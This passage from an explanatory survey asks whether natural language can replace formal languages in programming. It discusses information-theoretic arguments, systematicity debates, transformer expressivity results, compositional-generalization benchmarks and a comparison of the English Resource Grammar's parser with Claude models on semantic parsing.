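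Suppose H(Y) is 1,000 bits, R is 200 and Δ is 400. Then σ* is 800, and two tasks on either side of it compare like this:

| Task specificity | English needs at least | Formal language needs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 bits | 900 bits | 1,200 bits |
| 900 bits | 1,300 bits | 1,200 bits |

For the 500-bit task, English could save up to 300 bits by leaving out what doesn't matter. It might not save any, because the bit counts are only minimums for English and real English is redundant. For the 900-bit task, the formal language is at least 100 bits shorter.

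Wagner and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a picture of 250 by 250 pixels. There are 2^1,500,000 possible pictures of this size, so specifying any one of them in text with a 32-character alphabet takes about 300,000 characters, the length of a novel. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of these pictures are noise that nobody wants, but the example shows why an artist with an exact picture in mind is better off drawing it.

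### What the proof establishes

The bound for English fails at σ = 0, where every output is acceptable. The user needs to write nothing, yet the formula gives a minimum of 400 bits. The error in the proof is adding all of Δ, the penalty for describing Y exactly, to a partial description. A user who describes Y loosely can choose a description that happens to be short in English.

Information theorists have worked out the cost of loose descriptions for data compression. *Source Coding, Large Deviations, and Approximate Pattern Matching* gives a formula for the cost per symbol when a random code built for one distribution describes long stretches of data from another, with some error allowed. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

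```
cost = minimum of [ I(X; X̂) + D( Q_X̂ ‖ Q ) ]
```

X is the original, X̂ is the approximation the code delivers, Q is the distribution the code was built for, and Q_X̂ is the distribution of the approximations. The minimum runs over every way of approximating X within the allowed error. The second term is the penalty for the mismatch, which depends on the approximations, not the originals. When there is no limit on the error, the approximations can follow Q, and both terms are zero. Kontoyiannis and Zamir show in *Mismatched Codebooks and the Role of Entropy-Coding in Lossy Data Compression* that the penalty is close to the full divergence when the allowed error is small.

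The formula applies to English only by analogy, because English isn't a random code. Still, it suggests that part of the theorem holds for English. Near full specification, English needs about σ + Δ bits, which is 1,400 in the example, compared with 1,200 for the formal language. The formal language needs fewer bits there as long as R is smaller than Δ, a condition that Wagner and colleagues state themselves.

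The proof doesn't establish the value of σ above which the formal language needs fewer bits than English. If the penalty grew in proportion to σ, English would need 1.4σ bits, and the two would need the same number at about σ = 857 instead of 800. If the penalty were still only 100 bits at σ = 900, English would need 1,000 bits, fewer than the formal language.

Most programming tasks are also less fully specified than they seem, because Y is an entire program, including its variable names. The reminder query in the first section would work equally well with abbreviations other than `c` and `i`, or with its two tables in the opposite order. An owner can be completely strict about who gets a reminder and still accept an enormous number of different programs. Wagner and colleagues do separate requirements on the outcome from requirements on the code, such as readability, and grant that a user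 who demands little of the code leaves the model a lot of freedom. But requiring exact behavior isn't enough to put a task above the threshold.

The theorem does not account for the fact that formal languages can leave things out too. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents a language in which the programmer writes only conditions on the result, and an LLM writes the code. The whole program for finding the largest number in a non-empty list is a header and two conditions: the result must be in the list, and no number in the list may exceed it. The program does not specify how to search the list. Because a formal description like this one doesn't have to include every detail of the finished program, formal language could sometimes be the shorter choice even for tasks of low specificity.

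### Length, effort and shared context

Wagner and colleagues assume that shorter descriptions are more efficient. The English reminder instruction has 76 characters and the SQL query about 165. That difference is perhaps a minute of typing for somebody who knows SQL, but an owner who doesn't would have to learn it, which takes far more effort than writing either version. Wagner and colleagues accept that learning may raise the threshold but say, without proof, that it should not remove it. Learning may well remove the threshold for an owner who needs one query a year.

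Counting length also ignores the consequences of mistakes, and including them would favor the formal language. "Older than 30 days" is short because it leaves out the starting date, which causes problems for the owner later. The theorem also assumes that one description is enough, but real users often need several. Wagner and colleagues cite a study in which people using the image generator Midjourney wrote longer and more complex prompts as they kept trying.

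In practice, the most important part of the theorem is probably that a description has to contain whatever its reader cannot get elsewhere. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite a study of beginners' prompts that fits this. Prompts succeeded mainly because of the information in them, and rewording a failed prompt without adding information rarely helped.

A reader can learn a lot from context, though. Wagner and colleagues argue that the translation gap persists however capable the model is. That is true if p_NL is one fixed distribution for all of English, but an LLM's probabilities depend on the text it has already seen. "Invoice", for example, is more likely to appear in a conversation about billing than in English overall. If the owner has already explained that "older" counts from the due date, the next instruction need not repeat it. Brooker (2025), in *On the success of ‘natural language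 programming’*, compares this to giving directions to a restaurant down the road, where there is no need to start from the listener's birthplace.

Somebody has to write the context, just as somebody has to write the libraries that make programs short. People also close the gap by giving up ordinary English. The Midjourney users learned "magic words" such as "4k" and "artstation", which improved the pictures regardless of what the words usually mean. A billing office that fixes the meaning of "older", "overdue" and "customer" for all its instructions has started to design a notation, much as the Symphony specification gradually became more like code.

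### Syme's reply

Don Syme, a researcher at GitHub, which now offers workflows written in natural language, thinks that matching the precision of code is the wrong aim. Syme's *On Natural Language Programming* (2025) argues that well-written English is now good enough to guide computers repeatedly through tasks that matter to people. *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* (2025), also by Syme, compares the activity to constraint programming, in which the programmer states conditions and the computer looks for any solution that meets them. On this view, much of what critics call ambiguity is useful generality, and programming well often means specifying less.

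For example, the rule "Two people at the counter every day, and nobody works more than five days a week" allows many staff rotas. An owner who wrote out one rota in full would do more work and would have to start again whenever somebody fell ill. The reminder instruction leaves the order of the emails open, which is equally harmless.

The comparison with constraints is limited because a constraint program defines exactly which solutions are allowed, even though it leaves the choice among them open. Djinnlang, for example, can express the rules of Sudoku. A puzzle with few digits filled in has many solutions, but the rules still determine whether any given grid is one of them. English often leaves unclear which solutions are allowed. The owner would accept only one of the two ways of counting 30 days, and didn't notice that the sentence also allowed the other.

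Syme is therefore right about the details that a writer doesn't care about. Wagner and colleagues would agree, since their theorem favors English for loose tasks. Neither side has measured how much of everyday programming consists of such details.

### Is English the next level of abstraction?

Many programmers now describe English as the next step after machine code, procedures and objects. In *Is AI the next layer of abstraction?*, Seemann (2026) assesses this idea using Dijkstra's 1972 remark that abstraction should create "a new semantic level in which one can be absolutely precise". Seemann takes this to require at least that the translation from each level to the one below be well-defined and deterministic, and argues that in LLM-based coding it is neither. Seemann admits that older levels have gaps (the language C leaves some behavior unspecified) and that LLMs count as abstraction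 in the looser sense of getting more done with less.

The lack of determinism is the weaker of the two objections, since operators can make an LLM repeatable, but there would still be no defined translation. *Imprompt* (2026) makes a similar point about special languages for writing prompts. These languages have no fixed set of low-level instructions to translate into, so the meaning of a prompt program depends on how the software compiles it, and compiling it differently can change what the model does.

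Djinnlang shows that a precise level can exist with an unpredictable LLM inside the translation. Before it accepts a function, the LLM must prove that the conditions allow only one output for each input:

```
for all x, o₁, o₂:   pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂)  ⇒  o₁ = o₂
```

Here pre(x) means that the input x is valid, and q(x, o) means that output o meets the conditions for x. The LLM must also prove that at least one output meets these conditions, and a conventional program checks both proofs. If the programmer who wants the largest number forgot to require that the result be in the list, 7, 8 and 100 would all be acceptable answers for the list 3, 7, and the LLM could not prove that only one output is acceptable. The LLM may write different code each time, but every version that passes gives the same outputs and differs only in properties such as speed.

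Seemann's demand for determinism is thus stricter than necessary, because the outputs can stay the same even when the code changes. But Djinnlang's source language is formal. If an LLM wrote the conditions from an English request, the proof would show that the conditions have only one meaning, but the owner would still have to check that this meaning is the right one. *The Specification Spectrum* adds that a complete formal specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

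### Programmers already start from English

*The Specification Spectrum* also points out that little of ordinary programming is fully specified. Programmers routinely use other people's libraries after reading only a short description and a few function signatures, and an update can break their assumptions within days.

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, goes further and argues that almost all programs have always begun as requests in natural language. Customers ask for something vague, and programmers fill the gaps with common sense or ask questions, such as whether "daily average" means the mean or the median. Brooker says people have always arrived at specifications through such exchanges, but critics imagine going from a messy request to a perfect program in one step and count every further exchange as a failure.

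Brooker would go back to formal notation when conversation isn't enough. For example, a common bug in implementations of Paxos, a method for getting a group of computers to agree, comes directly from an ambiguity in a prose description of it. Such cases can be hard to recognize, because when a wrong answer looks right, nobody thinks to ask a follow-up question.

Some failures come from changes in what users need rather than from English. *Ambiguity in natural language interfaces for programming* describes a typical support request, in which a user complains about a rule they had requested three years earlier, before the company automated one client's account. The developer adds an exception for that client, and six months later the user wants to know why the rule no longer applies to it. A rule written in flawless SQL would have caused the same complaints. The page also quotes a reader who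 objects to comparing an LLM with a programmer, because people know their colleagues' skills and habits well enough to have some idea of what to check, but don't know an AI in that way.

Brooker's argument is a good answer to the claim that a program cannot start in English. It gives less support to English as the finished program, because the conversations Brooker describes normally end in code, which runs the same way every day and which other people can inspect. Programmers also find many of the gaps in a request by writing the code. A programmer who has to choose between a column for the invoice date and one for the due date has a reason to call the owner. An LLM that writes the query faces the same choice, and the owner benefits from the conversation only if the model asks instead of guessing. Researchers have used ambiguous instructions to test whether models ask.

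## Theory and tests of whether neural networks combine meanings by rule

The arguments about English would apply to any reader, human or machine, but another objection is about neural networks themselves. A grammar-based parser builds a sentence's meaning from its parts, while a network trained on text may only have learned which outputs tend to go with which sentences. It might then do well on familiar instructions but fail unpredictably when the same words appear in a new combination.

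### The phrase-book argument

The classic version dates from 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* compared two ways of knowing a language. People who memorize an enormous phrase book can learn any part of it without the rest, so they might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that it is raining. But any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property *systematicity*, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others.

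A grammar explains systematicity easily. A parser that handles "The customer owes the supplier" will also handle "The supplier owes the customer", because both sentences use the same dictionary entries and rules. A neural network doesn't have to contain such entries. Its designers could build one that handles both sentences or one that handles only the first, so the architecture doesn't explain why people always understand both.

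Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits do, but thought the symbols would then explain the behavior. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents this as a dilemma for people who model the mind with networks. Either the network fails to reproduce what people do, or it succeeds by implementing the symbols that its advocates wanted to do without. The second outcome would disappoint a psychologist looking for a new theory of the mind, but it wouldn't matter to a small business owner, whose reminders would reach the right customers whether the network had replaced the parser or contained one.

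The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa used the same argument against symbolic systems. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts his example of a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) that works with the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. A programmer can make it produce "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". Building sentences out of parts doesn't guarantee both, because the rules also have to treat similar parts alike. Working grammars can also have accidental gaps, as Zettlemoyer and Collins's parser did.

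Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reply that a symbolic system is systematic by default, because a programmer has to add a restriction to make it accept one sentence but not its mirror image. They imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would get every sentence right but would not explain why those four belong together.

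This matters in practice as well as in psychology. If a grammar puts "customer" and "supplier" in the same category, its author can see from the rules that an instruction that works with one word will parse with the other. Testing a network on instructions about customers gives some evidence about how it will handle suppliers, but no guarantee.

### Form without meaning

A newer objection, made by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), is that text alone cannot teach meaning. The paper followed a long Twitter dispute that, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, started with a blog post. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They argue that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn this relation because its training data contains the expressions but not the intentions.

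In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, a clever octopus taps the undersea cable between two people on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. But when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it knows nothing of bears or sticks. Bender and Koller also imagine a network trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never on a program's inputs and outputs, and they argue that nobody should expect it to run a program correctly.

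Current LLMs can also learn from people's judgements of their responses, which carry information about what those people wanted. Public code contains many unit tests, which state what a piece of code should output. Bender and Koller grant that such tests could help a network learn what Java means, provided it could recognize them as tests.

A stronger reply applies when the LLM is a translator. It then has to turn one form, English, into another, SQL, and the database connects the word `invoices` to the actual invoices. A grammar-based parser likewise derives Invoice(y) from "invoice" without any contact with invoices, and a person ties the symbol to a table. If this lack of contact ruled out LLMs, it would rule out hand-written grammars too. Bender and Koller are right that the owner's intention isn't in the text, but a parser has no better access to it than an LLM.

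### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Both objections leave open what a network could do with the best possible weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Theorists have partly answered this question for transformers, the kind of network inside nearly all LLMs.

A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, all positions simultaneously gather information from other positions and update their own lists. A longer text adds positions but not layers, so the network does more work in parallel but can't take more steps in a row.

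*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that, with realistic numerical precision, a single pass of a transformer can recognize only languages in a class called TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve, as long as the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The proof replaces each operation in each layer with a small circuit and connects the circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is also fixed.

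Nested structure can need more depth than this. Suppose the owner's rule for reminders includes this condition:

```
Late ∧ ( ¬Disputed ∨ ( DisputeAge > 60 ∧ ¬( Escalated ∨ Settled ) ) )
```

The obvious way to evaluate a nested formula is to start with the innermost brackets and work outward, which takes at least one round for each level. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a transformer that matches brackets this way. It first compares each position with its immediate neighbors, which finds pairs such as `()`. It then compares each remaining bracket with its nearest unmatched neighbors, which finds the pairs one level further out. Cleverer methods can match brackets without a new round for every level. But nobody has found a fixed-depth TC⁰ circuit that evaluates every nested formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, and most theorists believe none exists.

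The limit applies even without nesting. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, note that a fixed-depth transformer can't recognize all regular languages, which are the languages that a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory can recognize. Like the belief about nested formulas, this depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a related class called NC¹.

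Jerad and colleagues also showed how a transformer could recognize any context-free language, the standard model of nested syntax. For an input of N tokens, it is enough to repeat a block of layers about log N times and use about N⁶ blank tokens as scratch space. If the grammar gives every sentence at most one parse, about N³ blank tokens are enough, with about (log N)² repetitions. Ignoring constant factors, a 20-word sentence would take 64 million blank tokens in general, or 8,000 if the grammar is unambiguous. Methods that need less scratch space may exist, but with the known ones, ambiguity greatly increases the space a transformer needs, and it causes problems for hand-written grammars too.

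### Writing out the steps

LLMs also have a simpler way to get more steps. When a model writes intermediate text before its answer, known as a *chain of thought*, each new token gets its own pass through all the layers and can draw on everything written so far. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the model's power depends on the amount of this text:

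| Intermediate tokens, for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | All regular languages, but not all context-free ones unless a much faster parsing method exists |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last row includes parsing a sentence with any context-free grammar that the user supplies along with it.

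The proof uses the text as a computer's memory. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, each new token records one step of a Turing machine, including what the machine wrote on its tape and which way it moved. To read the tape at the current position, the transformer adds up the past moves, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and looks up what it wrote.

Since a grammar-based parser is a computer program, a transformer with suitable weights and enough steps could run one. For example, it could carry out the four-step derivation of "customer with an unpaid invoice" exactly. Limits on what transformers can compute therefore don't rule out exact semantics, as long as the models are allowed to write out their work. However, the proofs of this use hand-picked weights and a simplified attention mechanism, so they don't show that training on text would produce such weights.

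### Sentences of ordinary length

The limits on a single pass concern inputs of unlimited length, but people write short instructions, such as the 14-word reminder instruction. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates that a transformer with 32 layers, as in some small LLMs, can recognize regular languages for inputs of up to 107 tokens. With 80 layers, the limit is about 440,000 tokens.

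Regular languages don't allow unlimited nesting, but sentences seldom nest deeply either. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which most readers can't follow, although it puts only two clauses inside a third. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies grammars that limit the depth of nesting, and constructs transformers for them in which the number of layers grows only in proportion to that depth.

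The size of each layer could still be a problem. In this construction, the number of neurons grows with the square of the number of grammar rules and in proportion to the number of possible tree shapes. The number of tree shapes grows quickly. For example, eight prepositional phrases can be attached in 4,862 ways. But a real LLM may use a method that takes fewer neurons, and there is no proof that it needs this many.

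The theorems therefore give little reason to expect failure on one-sentence instructions. They are more relevant to a long policy with many nested exceptions, particularly if the model has to answer immediately.

### Tests with held-out combinations

Theory can't tell us what networks learn in practice, so researchers built datasets that leave certain combinations of familiar words out of the training data. In SCAN, from 2018, a network translates commands into actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, "jump" appears in training only by itself, translated as JUMP. The test includes commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". Anyone who knows "jump" and has learned what "walk twice" means should also understand "jump twice".

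Two more datasets followed in 2020. COGS asks for logical forms. The correct answer for "A balloon was drawn by Emma" is

```
balloon(x₁) ∧ draw.theme(x₃, x₁) ∧ draw.agent(x₃, Emma)
```

where x₃ is the act of drawing. Some of its test sentences use a noun as the object of a verb after the training data has shown it only as a subject, much like John and the girl.

In CFQ, a network must turn questions into database queries. The hardest tests use training and test data in which individual words and rules are about equally common, but their combinations differ as much as possible. Keysers and colleagues, who created CFQ, report that ordinary networks got more than 97% of the queries right when the test questions were a random sample, but less than 20% on the hardest tests.

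Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, ran a standard transformer on SCAN and COGS, and compared it with one trained by their own method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). The table gives the share of outputs that were exactly right:

| Test | Standard transformer | With MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random test commands | 100% | 99.98% |
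| SCAN, "jump" in new commands | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 0% | 99.94% |
| COGS, familiar kinds of sentence | 99.88% | 99.66% |
| COGS, familiar words in new roles | 93.92% | 99.13% |

The standard transformer got every random test command right but almost every new "jump" command wrong. A high score on randomly chosen test sentences is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the rules.

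MLC changes the training but keeps the same type of network. For these two benchmarks, it repeatedly changes the meanings of words during training, so memorizing what "jump" means doesn't help. The network has to get the meaning from examples in its input and then apply it. The improvement suggests the earlier failures came more from what the training rewarded than from the architecture.

But even with MLC, the network got nothing right on SCAN commands that required longer outputs than those in training, or on the three kinds of COGS sentence with new or more complex structures. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that other methods score near-perfectly on these datasets, but need either extra training data or major changes to the network that nobody has shown to work beyond the benchmarks.

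### Errors of composition and errors of length

A wrong output can mean that the network combined the words incorrectly, or only that it couldn't produce an answer of the required length. Goodale and Mascarenhas's experiments on Lake and Baroni's most systematic network help distinguish these two causes.

This network learned small artificial languages from examples in its input. Some made-up words stood for colors, and others for operations such as "repeat three times". Lake and Baroni reported that the network got all ten test instructions right, while people given the same instructions got 80.7% right.

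Goodale and Mascarenhas first changed how many times the repeating word repeats a color. The network could learn to repeat it two to eight times, the range it had seen in training, but not once or nine times. It also failed to copy answers of those last two lengths when they were included in its input. Copying requires no composition, so length explains at least part of this failure.

Length can't explain another failure, because the correct answer had only six colors, well within the range. Translated into English, the instruction was "red surround blue after blue thrice". "Surround" puts a red on each side of the blue, and "after" reverses the order of the two halves, so the correct answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. Goodale and Mascarenhas tried the instruction with all 4,320 ways of assigning the made-up words and colors, and the network was right 46% of the time. In another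 24% of cases, the answer fitted a different grouping of the words, and in the remaining 30% it fitted no grouping. The choice of color should make no difference, but accuracy was 62% when green took blue's place and 16% when yellow did. The network had succeeded on the nearly identical instruction "blue surround blue after blue thrice".

So the network hadn't learned the rule, despite its perfect score on ten instructions. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new instructions, so the comparison with humans remains open. The network has only about 1.4 million parameters, so its failures are weak evidence of what a large language model can learn.

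### Prompted language models

Researchers can test an LLM by putting a few examples in the prompt instead of training a network for the task. The results depended heavily on how the prompt divided up the work. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2022) used prompts that had an OpenAI model split each SCAN command into shorter ones, translate the shortest first, and build the longer translations from those. With 14 worked examples, the model got at least 99% right on the test with longer outputs. The same model got 16% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompts.

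The prompts also let the model write `"JUMP" * 2` instead of JUMP JUMP, and a script expanded the shorthand. This made long answers much easier to write, but the model still had to combine the meanings of each command's parts. The model may have seen SCAN in training, since it had been public for years, but memorized answers should have helped with both kinds of prompt. A fairer criticism is that the researchers' examples showed the model how to split up the commands, which is part of what a grammar does.

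In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, also from 2022, Drozdov and colleagues left more of this to the model by having it parse each question first. Their method averaged 95% on the hardest CFQ tests, using examples chosen from only 1% of the training data.

These successes didn't carry over to every task. GPT-4 got only 58% right on Lake and Baroni's artificial-language task, according to Goodale and Mascarenhas. Since that task gives made-up words arbitrary meanings, a model can't rely on having seen the words before. *CompoST* (2025) tested whether LLMs could turn complex questions into database queries when they had already seen all the parts. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.45 to 0.09 as the questions became less like the examples. Even when the input contained all the necessary information, no model scored above 0.57 on the easiest set. Missing vocabulary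 can't explain that result, although a query can also fail because of a small syntax error.

Those models are now well behind the best ones, so their scores do not show what current LLMs can do. High scores on the old benchmarks wouldn't show that a model combines meanings by rule either, because SCAN, COGS and CFQ have been on the internet long enough for almost any new model to have been trained on them. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) still uses all three. New words with randomly assigned meanings make a better test, especially if researchers score the composition separately from the answer's length and format.

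Neural models can, in principle, do exact semantics. A transformer that writes out its steps has enough computing power to run a parser, and prompted LLMs have combined familiar words correctly in almost all the cases of some demanding tests. But no proof shows that a trained LLM follows the rules on every sentence, and one network with a perfect test score turned out not to. For an owner who wants to rely on an LLM's translation, the more important questions are how often the model is right on real sentences and whether a grammar does any better on the same ones.

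## Direct comparisons of parsers and language models on the same sentences

In September 2026, Dan gave a grammar-based parser and two LLMs the same English sentences and checked their answers against the same formal meanings. The parser did far better. Dan also gave each system a formal meaning and asked for the sentence, and the stronger LLM beat the parser's software on this reverse test. Both results depend on how the test's grammar, the English Resource Grammar (ERG), represents meaning.

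### The English Resource Grammar

The toy grammar for "customer with an unpaid invoice" had five dictionary entries and two rules. The ERG has 44,366 entries, 298 rules for building phrases and 100 for word forms, according to *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025). Linguists have been writing it since 1993. *Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger, 2024) traces the grammar's origins partly to Verbmobil, a German project on translating spoken conversation. The ERG's 2025 release finds an analysis for 94% of reasonably well-edited English, though not necessarily the right one.

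ACE is the program that applies the grammar. The name stands for Answer Constraint Engine, according to DELPH-IN, the open-source project that develops both. ACE finds the trees the rules allow for a sentence, ranks them with a statistical model and returns the highest-ranked one. If the rules allow no tree, it returns nothing.

The output is a graph of predicates and arguments in Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS). Cao, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Knowledge-Intensive and Data-Intensive Semantic Parsers*, give the predicates for "The drug was introduced in West Germany this year":

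```
The          _the_q
drug         _drug_n_1
was          (none)
introduced   _introduce_v_to, parg_d
in           _in_p
West         named, compound_name, proper_q
Germany      named, proper_q
this         _this_q_dem
year         _year_n_1, loc_nonsp
```

Names that start with an underscore come from particular words. The others describe the grammar: `parg_d` marks a passive verb, and `loc_nonsp` marks a time phrase without a preposition. Knowing English is enough to understand this sentence, but not to guess that "introduced" should be `_introduce_v_to`.

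MRS also leaves the order of quantifiers open, so one MRS can cover both readings of "Send a reminder to every customer". Even with a perfect parse, the billing system would still have to select one.

### Scoring both directions

Dan took the sentences from the Redwoods treebank, a collection of news, Wikipedia articles, tourism texts, fiction and dialogue. Each sentence comes with an MRS that a person selected, which served as the correct answer. The LLMs were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each prompt contained a short instruction, three worked examples and the item to convert, but no list of the ERG's predicates.

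Dan scored the parses of 998 sentences in several ways. The strictest, *exact match*, requires the whole graph to be correct except for variable names.

A second measure breaks each graph into small facts, such as "this predicate occurs", "this is the object of that verb" or "this verb is in the past tense". It then computes F1, which combines the share of the system's facts that are correct (precision, P) with the share of the correct facts that the system found (recall, R):

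```
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

If the correct graph has 25 facts and a model writes 20, of which 15 are right, then precision (P) is 75%, recall (R) is 60% and F1 is 67%.

Smatch is a more lenient measure. It pairs up the nodes of the two graphs in whatever way makes the most facts agree, then counts the facts that agree. To test how lenient it is, Dan replaced every predicate name in the correct graphs with nonsense, and the altered graphs still scored 79.2.

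| Parsing, 998 sentences | ACE | Opus 5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output readable as MRS | 97.1% | 96.3% | 99.4% |
| Exact match | 50.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| F1 on facts | 91.0 | 65.5 | 57.2 |
| Smatch | 94.3 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| Predicates named exactly | 92.8% | 73.9% | 65.5% |
| Links found between correctly named predicates | 94.8% | 84.0% | 74.1% |

Opus got about 14 sentences completely right and Sonnet about 6. The models look worse on exact match than in the other rows because a single error makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If a system names each predicate correctly 74% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets every name right in a graph of 14 predicates only 1.5% of the time. At 93% accuracy per predicate, it gets every name right 36% of the time.

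ACE also had an unfair advantage. The correct answers were analyses from the same version of the grammar, and ACE's ranking model had trained on a treebank that included these sentences. Even with this advantage, its first choice did not match the correct answer for half the sentences, and it would probably do worse on new text. Choosing among readings is still hard after thirty years of work on the grammar.

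For the reverse task, Dan used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of words a generated sentence shares with the original. On almost 10,000 items, Opus scored 76.3 and Sonnet 65.7. Neural networks trained for this task had scored 66.1 with 72,000 training examples and 77.2 with about a million more. ACE could write a sentence for only 79% of the items, and scored 61.8 on those.

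ACE's low score comes largely from its ranking model, which was not trained to choose well-written sentences. On the items ACE could handle, taking the shortest of its top ten candidates raised the score to 69.0, and having Sonnet pick the most fluent raised it to 71.3.

The LLMs might have seen these public sentences in training. To check, Dan replaced a noun in 140 of the items, which lowered their BLEU score by about 3 points. Memorization may have helped a little, but it doesn't explain the results.

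### Wrong meaning or unfamiliar notation?

If the models had misunderstood these sentences, no billing system should rely on them, but the result matters much less if they only used the wrong names for things they understood, since few people want their instructions converted to MRS.

In a round-trip test, Dan had ACE parse the sentences that the models had written from MRS, then compared the results with the original MRS. A sentence that swapped the customer and the supplier would lose points on this test, though it could still score well on BLEU. Opus scored 89.8 and Sonnet 85.4. The original human sentences scored only 91.0 because ACE makes mistakes too. Opus can therefore read MRS, including who does what to whom, nearly as well as this test can measure.

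However, reading a graph is easier than writing one, because the predicate names contain English words and the graph already specifies every attachment. A model has to decide whether "with" attaches to the customer or to the sending when it parses "customer with an unpaid invoice", but not when it generates that phrase from a graph. The round trip shows that the models can interpret the notation, but not that they find the right reading of a sentence.

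Many of the parsing errors look harmless. In one sentence, both models split "send back" into two predicates where the ERG has one. Elsewhere, a model wrote `_find_v_1` instead of `_find_v_mental`. When Dan ignored such sense labels and all the links, comparing only the words behind the predicates, F1 rose to 84 for Opus and 78 for Sonnet. Software that read these graphs could fix some of the predicate names with a lookup table.

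The missing links are more worrying. Among the predicates that each system named correctly, Opus missed 16% of the links and ACE missed 5%. Wrong labels on the links can't explain these errors, since ignoring the labels raised Opus's score for links only from 73.6 to 76.1. Mostly, the models connected the wrong things. In an instruction to the billing system, a wrong connection could cause the system to send the invoice along with the reminder, instead of selecting the customers who have an invoice.

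Even some of these errors may come from differences in notation, because linguists can draw the same meaning as a graph in several ways. Nobody checked by hand which of the wrong links would have misled a reader. Notation probably explains most of the gap in exact match, given how well the models read MRS, but a fair number of the wrong links could be real misreadings. Dan reports that more examples and longer thinking did not close the gap, and suggests that constrained decoding, which blocks output that breaks a formal grammar, might narrow it.

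### Networks that have studied the notation

If the notation is the main obstacle, a neural network given thousands of MRS graphs should do much better than one given three. Older experiments confirm this. Cao and colleagues trained a network on about 35,000 sentences with ERG analyses, mostly without giving it any of the grammar's rules. On news text that was not in its training data, its Smatch score was 95.05, and ACE's was 93.69.

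Lin, Liu and Shang (2023), in *Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification*, went further and tested such a network on other kinds of text. They used T5, an early language model from Google, and trained it only on *Wall Street Journal* articles. These are some of their Smatch scores:

| Text | Trained T5 | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 96.56 | 87.14 |
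| Wikipedia | 90.12 | 80.25 |
| Customer emails | 93.15 | 97.25 |
| Scheduling meetings and hotels | 90.06 | 95.15 |
| Norwegian tourism | 87.13 | 93.58 |
| Average of all seven kinds other than the *Journal* | 91.50 | 92.63 |

ACE's low score on Wikipedia comes mostly from sentences it couldn't parse. On the rest, it scored 90.42, slightly higher than T5. T5 did better on text like its training data, and ACE did better on most other kinds. But the scheduling dialogues come from Verbmobil, the project in which the ERG partly began, so the ERG was partly developed for that kind of text. The results on customer emails are more relevant to a small business owner than those on the *Journal*.

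Lin and colleagues also found that the network's confidence helped identify its likely errors. On two of the test sets, fewer than half of its least confident predictions were correct, while ACE was correct on more than 90% of the same items. They built a system that gives more weight to ACE's answer where the network's confidence is low. It averaged 94.62 on the seven unfamiliar kinds of text, higher than either parser alone.

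The two kinds of parser often fail on different sentences. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the network was better at compounds such as "pilot union" (90% against 85%). ACE was better at the empty "it" in sentences like "It is suggested that the flight was canceled" (91% against 74%), because a grammar rule covers that use completely. Both failed almost every time on sentences like "Frank dug his way out of prison". The network's training data had no examples of this pattern, and ACE's grammar had no suitable entry for verbs like "dug" used this way.

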